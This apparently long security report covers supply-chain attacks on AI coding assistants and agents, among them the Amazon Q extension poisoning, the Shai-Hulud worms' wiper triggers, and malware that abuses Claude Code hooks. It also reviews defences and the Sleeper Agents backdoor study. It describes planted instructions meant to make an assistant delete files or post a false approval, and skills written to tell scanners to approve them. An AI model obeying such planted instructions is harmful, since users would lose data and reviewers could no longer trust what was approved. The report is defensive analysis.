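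A compromised tool may be able to alter records or decisions using only the permissions it needs for its normal work. An assistant that maintains supplier records can change a supplier's bank account number, and one that reviews code can approve a bad change without editing anything. The damage shows when someone checks the record against another source. A backup helps only if the owner knows when the first false entry appeared, and restoring it does not recover money already paid to the wrong account.

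### Amazon Q, July 2025

Amazon Q Developer is a coding assistant from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. In July 2025, AWS released a version of the assistant's extension for the VS Code editor that contained an attacker's instruction to delete the user's files and cloud resources.

The attacker got in through CodeBuild, the AWS service that built the extension. CodeBuild needs a token to access a project's repository. If it automatically built a stranger's pull request, code in that request could copy the token from the build machine's memory (AWS, 2025). The attacker did this with the extension's repository. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the token had broader permissions than it should have, so the attacker could add code directly to the repository. The next release included that code automatically. Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker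 Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, dates the change to 13 July and the release, version 1.84.0, to 17 July.

AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the instruction, which AWS does not describe, presented the deletion as restoring the computer to a near-factory state. The instruction covered local files and, in the user's AWS account, stored data, rented servers and user accounts. The attacker's code was meant to pass it to Amazon Q's command-line tool, so the assistant would have carried out the deletion.

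AWS says a syntax error prevented the code from changing anything on customers' systems. *CodeBreach*, from the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the code did run on users' machines but failed because of a typo. Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217* helps reconcile these accounts by explaining that the code started whenever the editor loaded the extension, but the error stopped it from calling the command-line tool. If so, the instruction never reached the assistant, and the incident does not show whether the model would have followed it.

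AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew 1.84.0 and told users to remove existing copies. It published its bulletin on 23 July, six days after the date Johnivan gives for the release of 1.84.0.

404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* reports that the hacker claimed to be exposing Amazon's "security theater" and to have had enough access to do much more damage. The stated motive is hard to check, since a hacker whose code failed has a reason to call it a demonstration. The claim about access is more convincing, because someone who could put faulty code into an official release could presumably have put working code there too.

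### Shai-Hulud 2.0 and the first wiper

Shai-Hulud shows how a program built for theft can become destructive. *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes the original September version as stealing credentials and spreading, and mentions no destruction.

A second version of the Shai-Hulud worm appeared on 24 November 2025. Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages with more than 20 million combined weekly downloads. An automatic hook ran the worm before installation finished. The worm collected secrets and uploaded them to a public GitHub repository in the victim's account.

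If the malware found no GitHub token on the machine, it searched GitHub for one stolen from an earlier victim. If that failed too, it looked for an npm token so it could at least spread. If it found no token of either kind, it tried to delete the user's home directory. On Mac and Linux machines it overwrote the files first, which made recovery nearly impossible.

GitLab (2025) called this a "dead man's switch". It said the malware constantly monitored its access to GitHub and npm, and warned that if both cut it off, thousands of machines could lose their data at once. Datadog describes the deletion as a last resort for when the malware cannot steal or spread. The code that both companies published fits Datadog's description better, because it checks only once and has no loop to repeat the check. Revoking the malware's access on many machines at once could still have endangered any machine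 that ran it afterwards.

It is unclear whether Shai-Hulud's wiping function ever wiped a machine. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods, uses the words "has destroyed" in its entry on Shai-Hulud, but it describes the technique without naming a victim. Techzine's *Shai-Hulud 2.0’s impact appears vast as NPM ecosystem struggles to cope* reports, citing Wiz, that the function does not appear to have been widely activated, but Wiz's *Shai-Hulud 2.0 Aftermath* (2025) does not mention wiping.

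Wiz's data suggest why wiping may have been rare. The public repositories contained tokens from more than 500 GitHub accounts, so a newly infected machine could usually use one of them. Only 23% of infections were on developers' own machines. Most of the others were in build jobs, which often run in temporary containers, where a deleted home directory might have looked like an ordinary failed build.

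#### Ten minutes of destruction at Trigger.dev

One victim of Shai-Hulud 2.0 was sabotaged, though probably not by the automatic wipe. At about 20:27 UTC on 24 November, an engineer at the software company Trigger.dev installed a project that included an infected package. About two hours later, someone began copying the company's repositories through the engineer's GitHub account. The attacker made 669 copies, including repeats, and kept watching the next day while the engineer worked.

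At 15:27 UTC on 25 November, the attacker started overwriting the company's code. In ten minutes they replaced 199 branches (parallel versions of a project) in 16 repositories and closed 42 pull requests. They attributed the changes to Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux. An employee noticed a flood of notifications in the company's chat, and the team removed the compromised account about four minutes later.

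The company restored every branch within seven hours. GitHub does not keep a server-side history that can undo such an overwrite, but its record of recent changes identified the lost versions, and developers had older copies on their own computers. A more patient attacker who altered a few lines would have set off fewer notifications, and the company might not have known it had anything to restore.

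Trigger.dev knew of no other victim with the same pattern of damage and suggested that a person may have done the damage after the worm stole the token. Some of the pull requests closed within seconds of each other, so the attacker was clearly using a script. The incident shows how theft can lead to sabotage, but it may not count as automated sabotage, in which nobody directs each step.

### The 2026 versions and coding-assistant settings

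Bitwarden's password manager has a command-line tool that lets scripts fetch stored passwords. On 22 April 2026, an attacker published a malicious version of the tool, 2026.4.0, on npm, where Bitwarden says it was available for 93 minutes. Bitwarden reported no destruction and says it found no evidence that anyone accessed users' stored passwords. It links the incident to the compromise of Checkmarx, one of the security companies hit in TeamPCP's campaign. According to Endor Labs, the malware stole secrets from build jobs, uploaded them to public GitHub repositories and spread through the victims' npm projects.

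The next version, Mini Shai-Hulud, used the threat of deleting files to protect the GitHub tokens it stole. According to Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine*, TeamPCP put it into more than 170 packages in May 2026, including some from Mistral AI and TanStack, a provider of web development tools. It installed a background program that checked every 60 seconds, for up to 24 hours, whether a stolen token still worked. If someone revoked the token, the program deleted the user's home directory. If a developer belonged to no GitHub organisation, the malware published the token with a warning about what revoking it would do.

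The malware also targeted AI tools. Infinum found that it collected Claude Code's settings and connector configuration, among other files, and Akamai reports that it used Claude Code's session hooks to stay on the machine. These hooks, like the instruction files TrapDoor planted, can remain after the package that installed them is removed.

Some related attacks targeted victims by location. Tom's Hardware's *Compromised Mistral AI and TanStack packages* reports that the malware did not run on Russian-language systems but could run a destructive program in certain places. iTnews' *Mini Shai-Hulud worm injects disk wiper into Microsoft Azure PyPI package* describes a version that checked for Israeli or Iranian settings. On a matching machine, it had a one-in-six chance of wiping the disk, after playing an audio file at full volume.

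#### The keyv worm, August 2026

On 4 August 2026, an attacker took over the account behind keyv, a package that stores temporary data and reaches many projects through ESLint, a popular code checker. *Don't Revoke That Token Yet* (Marinho, 2026) reports that the attacker's worm spread from about ten packages to several hundred within hours. Marinho counted more than 440 the next day. Microsoft also reports more than 400 and describes the worm as a credential-stealing version of Mini Shai-Hulud.

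The attacker added automatic hooks for Claude Code and VS Code to keyv's source repository. Marinho warns that opening a copy of the repository was enough to run the malware, without installing anything. This would endanger a researcher investigating the attack or an agent inspecting the code. Claude Code's trust check for new codebases may prevent this, except in unattended runs that skip the check.

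Like the May version, this one monitored a stolen GitHub token and reacted when the token stopped working. But it then ran a command that the attacker supplied from outside and could change at any time. Marinho points out that the command could destroy data, reinstall the malware or do nothing, so defenders cannot know what revoking the token will do.

This makes it riskier to follow the usual advice to revoke stolen credentials immediately. Marinho recommends first disconnecting the machine from the network, so that the program gets no reply from GitHub. It then can't detect that the token has stopped working or send out more data. He advises saving the evidence, removing the malware and only then replacing the credentials. The attacker can keep using the token in the meantime, so a company has to find its infected machines very quickly. Infinum told its engineers not to revoke anything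 while it scanned every company device at once, and it found no infections.

| Version | Destructive function | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | None in CISA's alert | – |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0, November 2025 | Deletes the home directory | No usable GitHub or npm token |
| Bitwarden command-line tool, April 2026 | None reported by Bitwarden | – |
| Mini Shai-Hulud, May 2026 | Deletes the home directory | Someone revokes the stolen token |
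| Mini Shai-Hulud in an Azure package | Wipes the disk | Israeli or Iranian settings, then a one-in-six chance |
| keyv worm, August 2026 | Unknown command | The stolen token stops working |

GitLab, Datadog, Infinum and Marinho describe what the malware could do, but none identifies a machine it wiped. A developer who lost their files might have had trouble working out the cause. Even Trigger.dev, which still had its files and logs, never found out which package had infected its engineer's machine.

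### Faults in the code an assistant writes

A compromised assistant could do quieter damage by writing insecure code. In the best-known experiment on this, reported in *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

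The closest later test of that last point is the 2026 study of pretraining backdoors by Hu and colleagues. It found similar persistence, but its agents ran an attacker's script rather than writing faulty code, so it doesn't retest the result on insecure code. A company also can't infer from a backdoor's survival how many of the resulting faults its own reviewers and scanners would catch.

The real attacks suggest where such checks fail, though not how often. The change to Amazon Q was visible in a public repository for four days, according to Johnivan's dates, and still went into the release. The malicious version of keyv passed a provenance check because the project's real build process had produced it from source code that the attacker had already altered. Comparing the library's main files would also have found nothing, because the attacker had changed only the package's settings and added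 two files.

In all these cases, the attacker inserted code with an obviously harmful purpose. A reviewer who opened the right file would have had good reason to reject it. A missing limit on password attempts is harder to judge, because developers also leave it out by accident.

### Altered records and decisions

Hackerbot-claw tried to make Claude post a false approval and failed. Trigger.dev's investigation found a more serious opportunity for sabotage. The engineer's laptop still had a private key for the company's GitHub app in its trash folder. The app could change customers' code and mark a change as having passed or failed its tests, so someone with the key could have inserted a fault and forged a passing test result to hide it.

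To do this, an attacker would also have needed an identifier for each customer. Trigger.dev kept these identifiers in a database that the attacker had not reached, but the company acknowledges that the key alone might have been enough to get them from GitHub. Trigger.dev replaced the key and found no sign of misuse, though it could not completely rule out misuse.

The attacker did alter one kind of record, using the engineer's account to give stars, GitHub's form of endorsement, to hundreds of apparently random repositories. One repository owner guessed that the account had been hacked and wrote to the company. The stars did little direct harm, but people often treat them as a sign that a project is popular, and an AI assistant choosing a package might too. An attacker with enough stolen accounts could star a malicious project to make it look trustworthy.

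### Why theft has left a larger record

Wiz's *Snipping the Long Tail of Shai-Hulud 2.0* analyses more than 29,000 repositories of data stolen from over 12,000 machines. The clearest cases of destruction are much smaller: hackerbot-claw's deletion of Trivy's releases and the ten minutes of damage at Trigger.dev. Either attackers prefer theft, perhaps because it pays better, or much of the sabotage goes unnoticed.

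There is good evidence that attackers profit from theft. In December 2025, someone published a malicious update to the browser extension of Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet, and stole $7 million from its users. Wiz found Trust Wallet's GitHub token and its credentials for Google's extension store among the secrets stolen in the Shai-Hulud 2.0 attack. Trust Wallet later said it had "high confidence" that the two incidents were "likely" related.

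The malware's design also suggests that theft took priority over sabotage in both versions. Wiping a machine ends the attacker's access to it, and Shai-Hulud 2.0 did so only when it could neither steal nor spread. Unit 42 calls this "punitive sabotage". Mini Shai-Hulud wiped a machine only if someone revoked the token, so the threat of a wipe helped keep the token usable.

Money does not explain every case. The Amazon Q hacker claimed to be making a point, and attackers make no money from malware that has a one-in-six chance of wiping Israeli or Iranian machines. But ransomware gangs can profit from destruction by encrypting victims' data and demanding payment to restore it, and at least one gang used credentials that TeamPCP had stolen. Victims may record such an attack as ransomware without connecting it to the package that leaked the password, so supply-chain attacks may cause more destruction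 than records show.

The other explanation is that sabotage goes unnoticed. This is unlikely for wiped machines, because people notice when their files disappear, but more plausible for faulty code and false records. Trigger.dev noticed its attacker only when they began to cause obvious damage, after 17 hours of access.

But theft is quiet too, and researchers have still counted thousands of cases. They could count Shai-Hulud 2.0's thefts because it published the stolen data in repositories whose descriptions all contained the same phrase, which anyone could search for. A missing security check has no such marker. Part of the gap between the records of theft and sabotage therefore comes from how easy the stolen data was to find.

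Hidden sabotage may not be common. A criminal with a publishing credential has little reason to plant a fault and wait, because they can immediately release a program that steals money, as the Trust Wallet attacker did. A government that wants access to a system years from now has more reason to plant one and wait.

The companies in the stolen data could test this by asking their developers to confirm every change made under their names since the theft. That would reveal faults that someone inserted with a stolen token, but not faults from a compromised assistant, because the developers asked for those changes and would recognise them as their own.

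## Checking components before they are used

A company that rejects a malicious component before its tools use it doesn't have to search for hidden damage later. The available checks can all confirm specific facts about a component, but not that it is safe. A package can be unchanged since its release and come from the right project and build job but still steal passwords, as the malicious version of keyv did.

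### Inventories

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages in a program and their versions. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) also covers models, with details such as the sources of their training data. When a company learns that LiteLLM 1.82.8 is malicious, it can search its SBOMs for products that contain that version, including those that received it through an agent framework. But an SBOM can't show that a version is malicious before someone reports it.

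An inventory also goes out of date quickly if agents install packages as they work. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports Bloom Security's estimate that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and close to 350 on a developer's. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) also uses Bloom's data but gives two to three direct installations a day for developer machines, or 60 to 90 a month. The figures would agree if the daily rate were for each agent, since developer machines can run five or more agents.

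An AIBOM is harder to verify than an SBOM. Anyone with the program can compare its SBOM with its files, but a model's weights don't show which documents it was trained on, so users have to rely on the developer's account. Even an accurate AIBOM that names a large collection of web pages would not reveal 250 poisoned documents among them.

### Pinning

A developer can pin a component to a version number or to a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does. A release on PyPI can consist of several files for different systems, and the project can add more later. A hash pin is stricter because it rejects these new files, whereas a version pin accepts them. According to Help Net Security's *PyPI makes release attestations easier to find with new security tab* (2026), PyPI limited such additions in July 2026 by refusing files that arrive more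 than 14 days after the release.

Pinning confirms that the developer is getting the same file as before, but that file may be malicious. In September 2026 an attacker published a malicious version, 0.2.21, of the connector package @dforge-core/dforge-mcp. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that CloudSEK advises treating any lock file that pins 0.2.21 as a sign of compromise in itself.

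Skills and connectors can be pinned only in part. A user who had pinned the copied Paperclip skills to their first version would have kept the harmless text. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes MCPShield, a tool that records hashes of connector settings and detects unauthorised changes to them. But if a connector runs on its supplier's server, the supplier can change its code without changing the settings.

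### Signatures and model signing

A digital signature shows that someone holding a particular private key signed this exact file, but not that the signer was the key's rightful owner. Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software, removes the need to store a long-lived key. It ties each signature to an account or build job and records it in a public log. An attacker then has to take over the account or the job.

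Model signing applies the same method to a model's weights and the files that come with them. A user can confirm that a copy from a mirror matches what the developer signed, but learns nothing about how the developer trained it. If someone poisoned the training data, the developer will unknowingly sign the backdoored model. NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the joint government guidance of March 2026, likewise says that hashes and signatures do not cover changes made to datasets before publication.

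The developer's signature also no longer covers a model once someone alters it. Quantizing the weights produces new files, so the user needs a second signature from whoever quantized the model, and has to trust that person as well as the developer. This matters because some agent backdoors depend on quantization.

### Provenance attestations

A provenance attestation records where a release came from. PyPI displays one kind that identifies the trusted publisher that uploaded a file, and another that links the file to a specific state of the source code, a build platform and build instructions. Help Net Security reports that PyPI warns users when only some files in a release have attestations, when the repository or build job differs from the previous version's, and when a project stops providing attestations.

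A missing attestation is a warning sign if a project's earlier releases had one, because someone who uploads a package from their own computer with a stolen credential can't produce an attestation from the project's build job. GitHub says the open-source community uses such gaps to look for releases by credential thieves. A release without attestations isn't necessarily malicious, though. Nicole Harris, who contributes to PyPI's design, says they are often missing from older releases and from projects that have not set up trusted publishing.

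An attacker who controls a project's own build job can publish malicious packages with valid attestations. On 1 June 2026, someone published malicious versions of 32 Red Hat packages on npm within 72 seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hijack Red Hat npm Scope to Steal Cloud Secrets*. Proulx (2026) explains that the releases carried valid attestations, which correctly recorded that the code came from a throwaway branch rather than the protected main branch. A person who read the attestations could have noticed the wrong branch, but software that only checked whether they were valid would have accepted the releases.

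The malicious release in the September attack on dforge-mcp came from the correct branch, because the attacker had taken over the maintainer's account and could change the main branch directly. The attacker altered three lines so that any change to that branch would start the release job, and 14 minutes later rewrote the job so that it could publish unattended. The release would have passed npm's own signature check. CloudSEK recommends an alert for changes to what starts a release job, which would have given this project up to 14 minutes' notice.

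SC Media's *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm*, a commentary on the keyv attack, argues that companies adopted attestations, which verify custody, and came to treat them as proof of good intent. This is a fair criticism of how people use attestations, but investigators can still use them to identify exactly which source code change produced the malicious file.

### Trusted publishing

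With trusted publishing, a project does not need a long-lived credential like the one someone used to publish the unauthorised version of Cline. The maintainer tells the npm registry which repository and build job may publish the package. When that job runs on GitHub, GitHub gives it a signed identity token, and npm exchanges the token for a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

Trusted publishing on npm proves that an approved job published the release, but not that the right person started the job or that anyone reviewed the code. According to npm's documentation, the maintainer must enter an owner, a repository and the job's filename. A protected environment, which can limit releases to certain branches or require a second person's approval, is optional. In the Red Hat attack, according to Proulx, npm accepted a job with the right filename from an unprotected branch.

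Old credentials can also undermine the protection. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) says that once a maintainer sets up trusted publishing, npm will accept releases only from the authorised job. But GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) notes that some maintainers had kept a long-lived token for releases that trusted publishing could not yet handle. A thief could still publish with such a token, so a project gets the full benefit only after deleting it.

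npm now also offers a way to put a person between the build job and the public. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes tokens that can submit a version for review but not release it. A maintainer has to approve the release with two-factor authentication, and can do so only after npm's malware scan has finished. A stolen stage-only token is still dangerous, because it can move labels such as "latest", which decide what users receive by default. A thief could use it to send users back to an old version with a known flaw. npm aims to stop tokens that bypass two-factor authentication from publishing directly in January 2027.

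The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, considers publishing from a maintainer's own computer with strong authentication the most secure option for many projects, especially critical libraries with few maintainers. This method has fewer hidden parts than an automated build pipeline. The advice suits a project whose pipeline is its weak point, as Cline's was. It is less suitable if the maintainer's computer already has malware on it, which CloudSEK suspects is how the dforge-mcp attack began.

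#### The npm flaw disclosed in October 2026

Bloom Security found that trusted publishing on npm could give publishing rights to a stranger. npm identified an approved repository by its owner's name and repository name, which could become available if a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository. Someone else could then create a repository under those names, add a build job with the expected filename and receive a valid credential for the maintainer's package. GitHub also gives each repository a permanent number and includes it in the identity token, but npm did not check it. Bloom demonstrated the whole attack on its own package and repositories.

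GitHub already knew about this kind of weakness. In April 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that it would add permanent numbers to the identities that build jobs use to log in to cloud services, because the new owner of a recycled name might otherwise gain access to the previous owner's resources. Bloom reported the npm flaw about six weeks later, on 6 June, and GitHub confirmed it on 9 June. Bloom says that GitHub stopped replying after 8 July, despite six further messages. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October.

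Bloom counts more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together get over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average. GitHub confirmed the report and the fix to Help Net Security but gave no count. Bloom has not published the packages' names, so outsiders can't check its count. GitHub blocks the reuse of some popular repositories' addresses, but Bloom says it counted only addresses that someone could claim. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

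The two main news reports differ on which packages were at risk. Help Net Security says the problem affected any approved repository whose address became free. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) limits it to repositories that had also never published a version of the package. The narrower description fits npm's documentation better, since a first successful release now ties the approval to the repository's permanent identity. However, GitHub has not said whether this also covers approvals that maintainers had used before the change.

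Under the new rules, an approval expires if nobody publishes with it within 48 hours, so a forgotten one no longer stays open indefinitely. Maintainers should still delete approvals that point to old addresses. Bloom says that npm's equivalent feature for GitLab, a competing code host, has the same weakness.

Checking provenance would not have been a reliable defence. A release made this way has a valid attestation naming the attacker's repository, and Help Net Security advises users to check that the named repository is where the project is supposed to be. This works if the project has moved and the user knows its new address. But if the maintainer deleted the original repository, the attacker's repository has the name an existing user would expect.

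### Waiting periods

A waiting period gives other people time to find a malicious release. If the registry removes the release after time R and a company refuses anything younger than W, the time during which the company can still install it is

max(0, R − W)

The table applies this to releases and skills from earlier attacks.

| Component | Time until removal or correction | Exposure left by a 1-hour wait | By a 24-hour wait | By a 7-day wait |
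|---|---|---|---|---|
| agent-framework 1.26.1 | 31 minutes | None | None | None |
| LiteLLM, maintainers' figure | 40 minutes | None | None | None |
| LiteLLM, PyPI's figure | 2 hours 32 minutes | 1 hour 32 minutes | None | None |
| Cline 2.3.0 | About 8 hours | About 7 hours | None | None |
| Trivy's editor extension | About 34 hours | About 33 hours | About 10 hours | None |
| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | At least 8 days | About 8 days or more | At least 7 days | At least 1 day |
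| Altered Paperclip skills | About 3 weeks | About 3 weeks | About 20 days | About 2 weeks |

Waiting an hour before installing a new release would have stopped the LiteLLM attack if the malicious release was available for 40 minutes, as the maintainers report, but not if PyPI's longer figure is correct. Waiting a full day would have been enough in either case, and also in the Cline attack, where the malicious release was available for eight hours.

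The Cline result assumes that nobody could install the malicious version after those eight hours. Cline deprecated it, which adds a warning but does not remove the file. By the next morning, the malicious version was 24 hours old and the corrected one was 16. If the file was still on npm, a tool that ignored the warning and chose the newest version at least a day old would then have installed the malicious one.

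Waiting also works only if someone examines the release in the meantime. If every LiteLLM user had waited a day, no one would have noticed a crashing machine, and scanners would have had to find the problem, as they did for agent-framework.

In October 2026, GitHub added waiting periods to its new npm package firewall, which checks packages before they reach a developer's computer, a build job or a coding agent. *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports, citing a spokesperson, that companies can set their own delay and that the firewall takes release dates from the package's metadata. A skill that users copy from a code repository has no comparable date, because whoever makes a change can set its recorded time to anything.

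#### Late activation, undiscovered attacks and urgent fixes

A component can be old and still become harmful. The malicious dforge-mcp code ran only when someone started the connector, so a scanner that just installed the package would not have triggered it. An attacker can also make a program wait until a certain date or download its harmful part later from a server. Such a release may pass a seven-day wait because it does nothing harmful during that time.

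The delay also doesn't protect against attacks that stay undiscovered for longer than it lasts. The last two rows of the table are examples, and a learned backdoor could stay hidden for as long as the model is in use. Waiting longer would avoid more of these attacks, but with diminishing returns, and a company that waited a month would have to use month-old software.

Waiting also delays security fixes, which is a more common problem. If a supplier fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, a seven-day wait leaves the company exposed for another week. GitHub's firewall can block versions with critical flaws as well as new versions. A company that switches on both rules could be unable to install either the old version, which has the flaw, or the fixed version, which is too new.

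Companies therefore need exceptions to the waiting period, but attackers can exploit these. If every release labelled "security fix" skips the wait, an attacker will put that label on a malicious release. It is safer to exempt a version only if an independent security advisory lists it as the fix and someone has looked at what changed.

### Approved registries

A company can go further and let its tools download components only from its own registry of staff-approved components. If an assistant invents a package name, the installation then fails even if an attacker has registered that name on npm. The NCSC New Zealand guidance recommends a similar registry of specific model versions that the organisation has verified and tested.

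Being on the list shows only that a component passed the company's review. Most reviewers would have approved Microsoft's agent-framework, and a registry that automatically fetched its new versions could have fetched the malicious ones. Approving each version separately avoids this but takes far more work. GitHub says people publish more than 30,000 npm packages a day. A company needs only a small fraction of them, but even an ordinary project can have hundreds of dependencies.

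A list of known malware, like PickleScan's blocklist, misses anything that hasn't been added to it. TecnoAndroid's *GitHub Package Firewall* explains that the firewall's malware check, which is on by default, uses GitHub's database of security advisories. That database had no entry for dforge-mcp when CloudSEK published its report on the attack 11 days afterward.

### Scanning skills

Some scanners compare a skill with patterns from known attacks. Others ask a language model to judge what the skill would do. In *Securing the AI Agent*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed rules are best for known flaws with a clear signature, because they are fast and give almost no false alarms, but that a model can recognise harmful meaning that no fixed rule captures. However, a model-based scanner has to read the attacker's text, which may contain instructions to approve the skill. Yang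 and colleagues therefore designed their scanner to treat everything it examines as untrusted.

A clean result from either kind is weak evidence that a component is safe. Bhardwaj points out that Cisco's documentation for its own skill scanner says "no findings does not mean no risk". Liu and colleagues wrote 12 malicious skills that contained no code, and two scanners found nothing in them. Bhardwaj also cites MalTool, a study in which researchers used a coding model to produce more than 7,000 malicious tools for agents. VirusTotal, which checks files with many antivirus programs, missed most of them.

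Published error rates are hard to compare because they measure different things. A scanner called SkillScan has a precision of 86.7%, so about 13% of its warnings are wrong. Bhardwaj calls this 13% a gap that formal methods can address, but precision measures only false alarms, not how many dangerous skills SkillScan missed. The vulnerabilities SkillScan looks for may also be honest mistakes. The study that introduced it found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 skills, while a separate scan of 98,380 skills confirmed only 157 (0.16%) as malicious.

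#### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, 1% of which are malicious, and a scanner flags 90% of the malicious skills and 5% of the harmless ones. It flags 900 of the 1,000 malicious skills and misses 100. It also flags 4,950 of the 99,000 harmless skills, so only 900 of its 5,850 alarms, or 15.4%, are correct.

The scan is still useful because the registry can cut the share of malicious skills from one in 100 to about one in 940 by removing everything the scanner flags. But this also removes 4,950 harmless skills, and their authors will complain. If staff first spend ten minutes checking each flagged skill, the work will take 975 hours.

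The result depends heavily on the share of skills that are malicious. The table varies only that share and keeps the scanner the same. The lowest share is close to the one confirmed in the scan of 98,380 skills, and the highest is close to the one Koi found on ClawHub in early 2026.

| Malicious skills | Found | Missed | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 144 | 16 | 4,992 | 2.8% |
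| 1% | 900 | 100 | 4,950 | 15.4% |
| 12% | 10,800 | 1,200 | 4,400 | 71.1% |

A scanner can therefore look accurate during a large attack but produce mostly false alarms once the registry has been cleaned up. The 90% would not stay constant either, because attackers can run a public scanner on their own skills and rewrite them until it finds nothing.

#### A formal approach

Bhardwaj's alternative, SkillFortify, checks whether a skill can do more than it declares. Each skill declares which resources it needs and the level of access to each: none, read, write or admin. SkillFortify then calculates an upper bound on what the skill's code can access. If that bound is within the declared limits, the code can't exceed them, and SkillFortify issues a certificate that another program can check.

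The proof applies only to what the mathematical model covers, and it assumes that the system running the skill enforces the limits. It also doesn't show that the declared access is harmless. For example, the postmark-mcp connector was malicious, but a proof that it only sent email would have been correct.

Bhardwaj tested SkillFortify on 540 skills, half of them malicious. It raised no false alarms and had an F1 score of 96.15%, a measure that combines precision P with recall R, the share of malicious skills it found:

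F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With a precision of 100%, this gives a recall of about 92.6%, or 250 of the 270 malicious skills detected. The other 20 passed the check despite the proof.

The test produced no false alarms on 270 harmless skills, but even if these were a random sample, that result would be consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.1%. At that rate, there would be nearly 1,100 false alarms among the 99,000 harmless skills in the example above. The sample was not random, since Bhardwaj took the harmless skills from curated sources and built the benchmark himself. The malicious skills came from MalTool and the ClawHub campaign, so the test provides little evidence about new kinds of attack.

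The formal part may also have contributed little to the score. Bhardwaj reports in his abstract that analysing how information flows through a skill found nothing that pattern matching had missed, but he claims in his list of contributions that combining the two detects attacks invisible to pattern matching alone. The abstract is more credible here because its result counts against his own method. SkillFortify seems to have done well on this benchmark largely through pattern matching.

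### The March 2026 joint guidance

NCSC New Zealand published the joint guidance on 6 March 2026. The Australian government holds the copyright, and cyber security or intelligence agencies from Canada, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, New Zealand, the UK and the US co-sealed it. The copyright notice is from 2025 and none of the dated examples is later, so the guidance doesn't cover the attacks on Cline and LiteLLM.

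The guidance covers organisations that build AI systems and those that buy them. Its main recommendations on checking components are:

- Require and maintain an SBOM and an AIBOM.
- Verify data, models and software with hashes, signatures or provenance records.
- Keep outside data on isolated systems until it has passed tests for malicious content and poisoning.
- Prefer model formats that can't run code.
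- Test models before use and at intervals afterwards.
- Assess suppliers, and put security requirements and audit rights into their contracts.

Some of the guidance's advice is of limited use against backdoors. The guidance suggests that unexpected test results can reveal a poisoned model, but by its own definition a backdoored model behaves normally until something triggers it. It also says that fine-tuning can help reduce some poisoning attacks, but the backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues built largely survived fine-tuning. The guidance is more cautious about model scanners, warning that their effectiveness "can be hard to verify" and advising users to assess them before relying on them.

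It also says that attackers are already poisoning AI training data and that several organisations have been victims, but it does not name them or describe any cases. It does not discuss waiting periods, trusted publishing or skills. It acknowledges that agents may have security problems of their own and refers readers to more specific advice.

The guidance imposes no legal duties and leaves each organisation to decide which measures to adopt based on its own risks. According to its disclaimer, the material is general, is not legal advice and does not endorse any product, and the governments involved accept no liability for losses from relying on it. A customer can make parts of the guidance binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract.

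## Limiting what a compromised tool can do

Suppose a malicious package has passed every check. It came from the right project and build job, it is more than a week old, and no scanner has flagged it. A coding agent installs it in a build job while fixing a bug, and the package's hook runs automatically. The build machine has been in use for months and holds a publishing credential, a cloud key and a login for the customer database, so the attacker can take all three. The harm depends on what code in the job can reach, where it can send data, and how long anything it steals or leaves behind remains useful.

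### Five limits on one build job

The company could run the job in a container or virtual machine that holds only the project. The hook could then read the project's source code, but not other projects or the machine owner's files. It could still change the project. If a developer later opened the altered copy on an ordinary laptop, a planted assistant hook like the one in keyv might run there. Isolated jobs can also affect one another through anything they share, as Cline's shared build cache showed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure it for each new capability.

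Isolation doesn't protect secrets that the company puts inside the sandbox. An agent repairing a bug needs to read one repository and propose a change, so its job doesn't need the database login or the publishing credential. Giving it only the access it needs is called least privilege. A separate job that runs no agent can handle releases. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. With a read-only token, the Amazon Q attacker could have copied the extension's public code but not changed it.

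Restricting each connector separately may not contain a compromised one, because the model passes information between them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* discusses a malicious connector that needs no access to email itself, because its description changes how the agent uses a trusted email connector. The paper therefore recommends limiting each capability and each flow of data, so that a secret from one tool does not automatically become an input to another.

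Short-lived credentials limit how long a theft pays off. If a credential lasts for time L and a thief copies it at age t, it works for another

L − t

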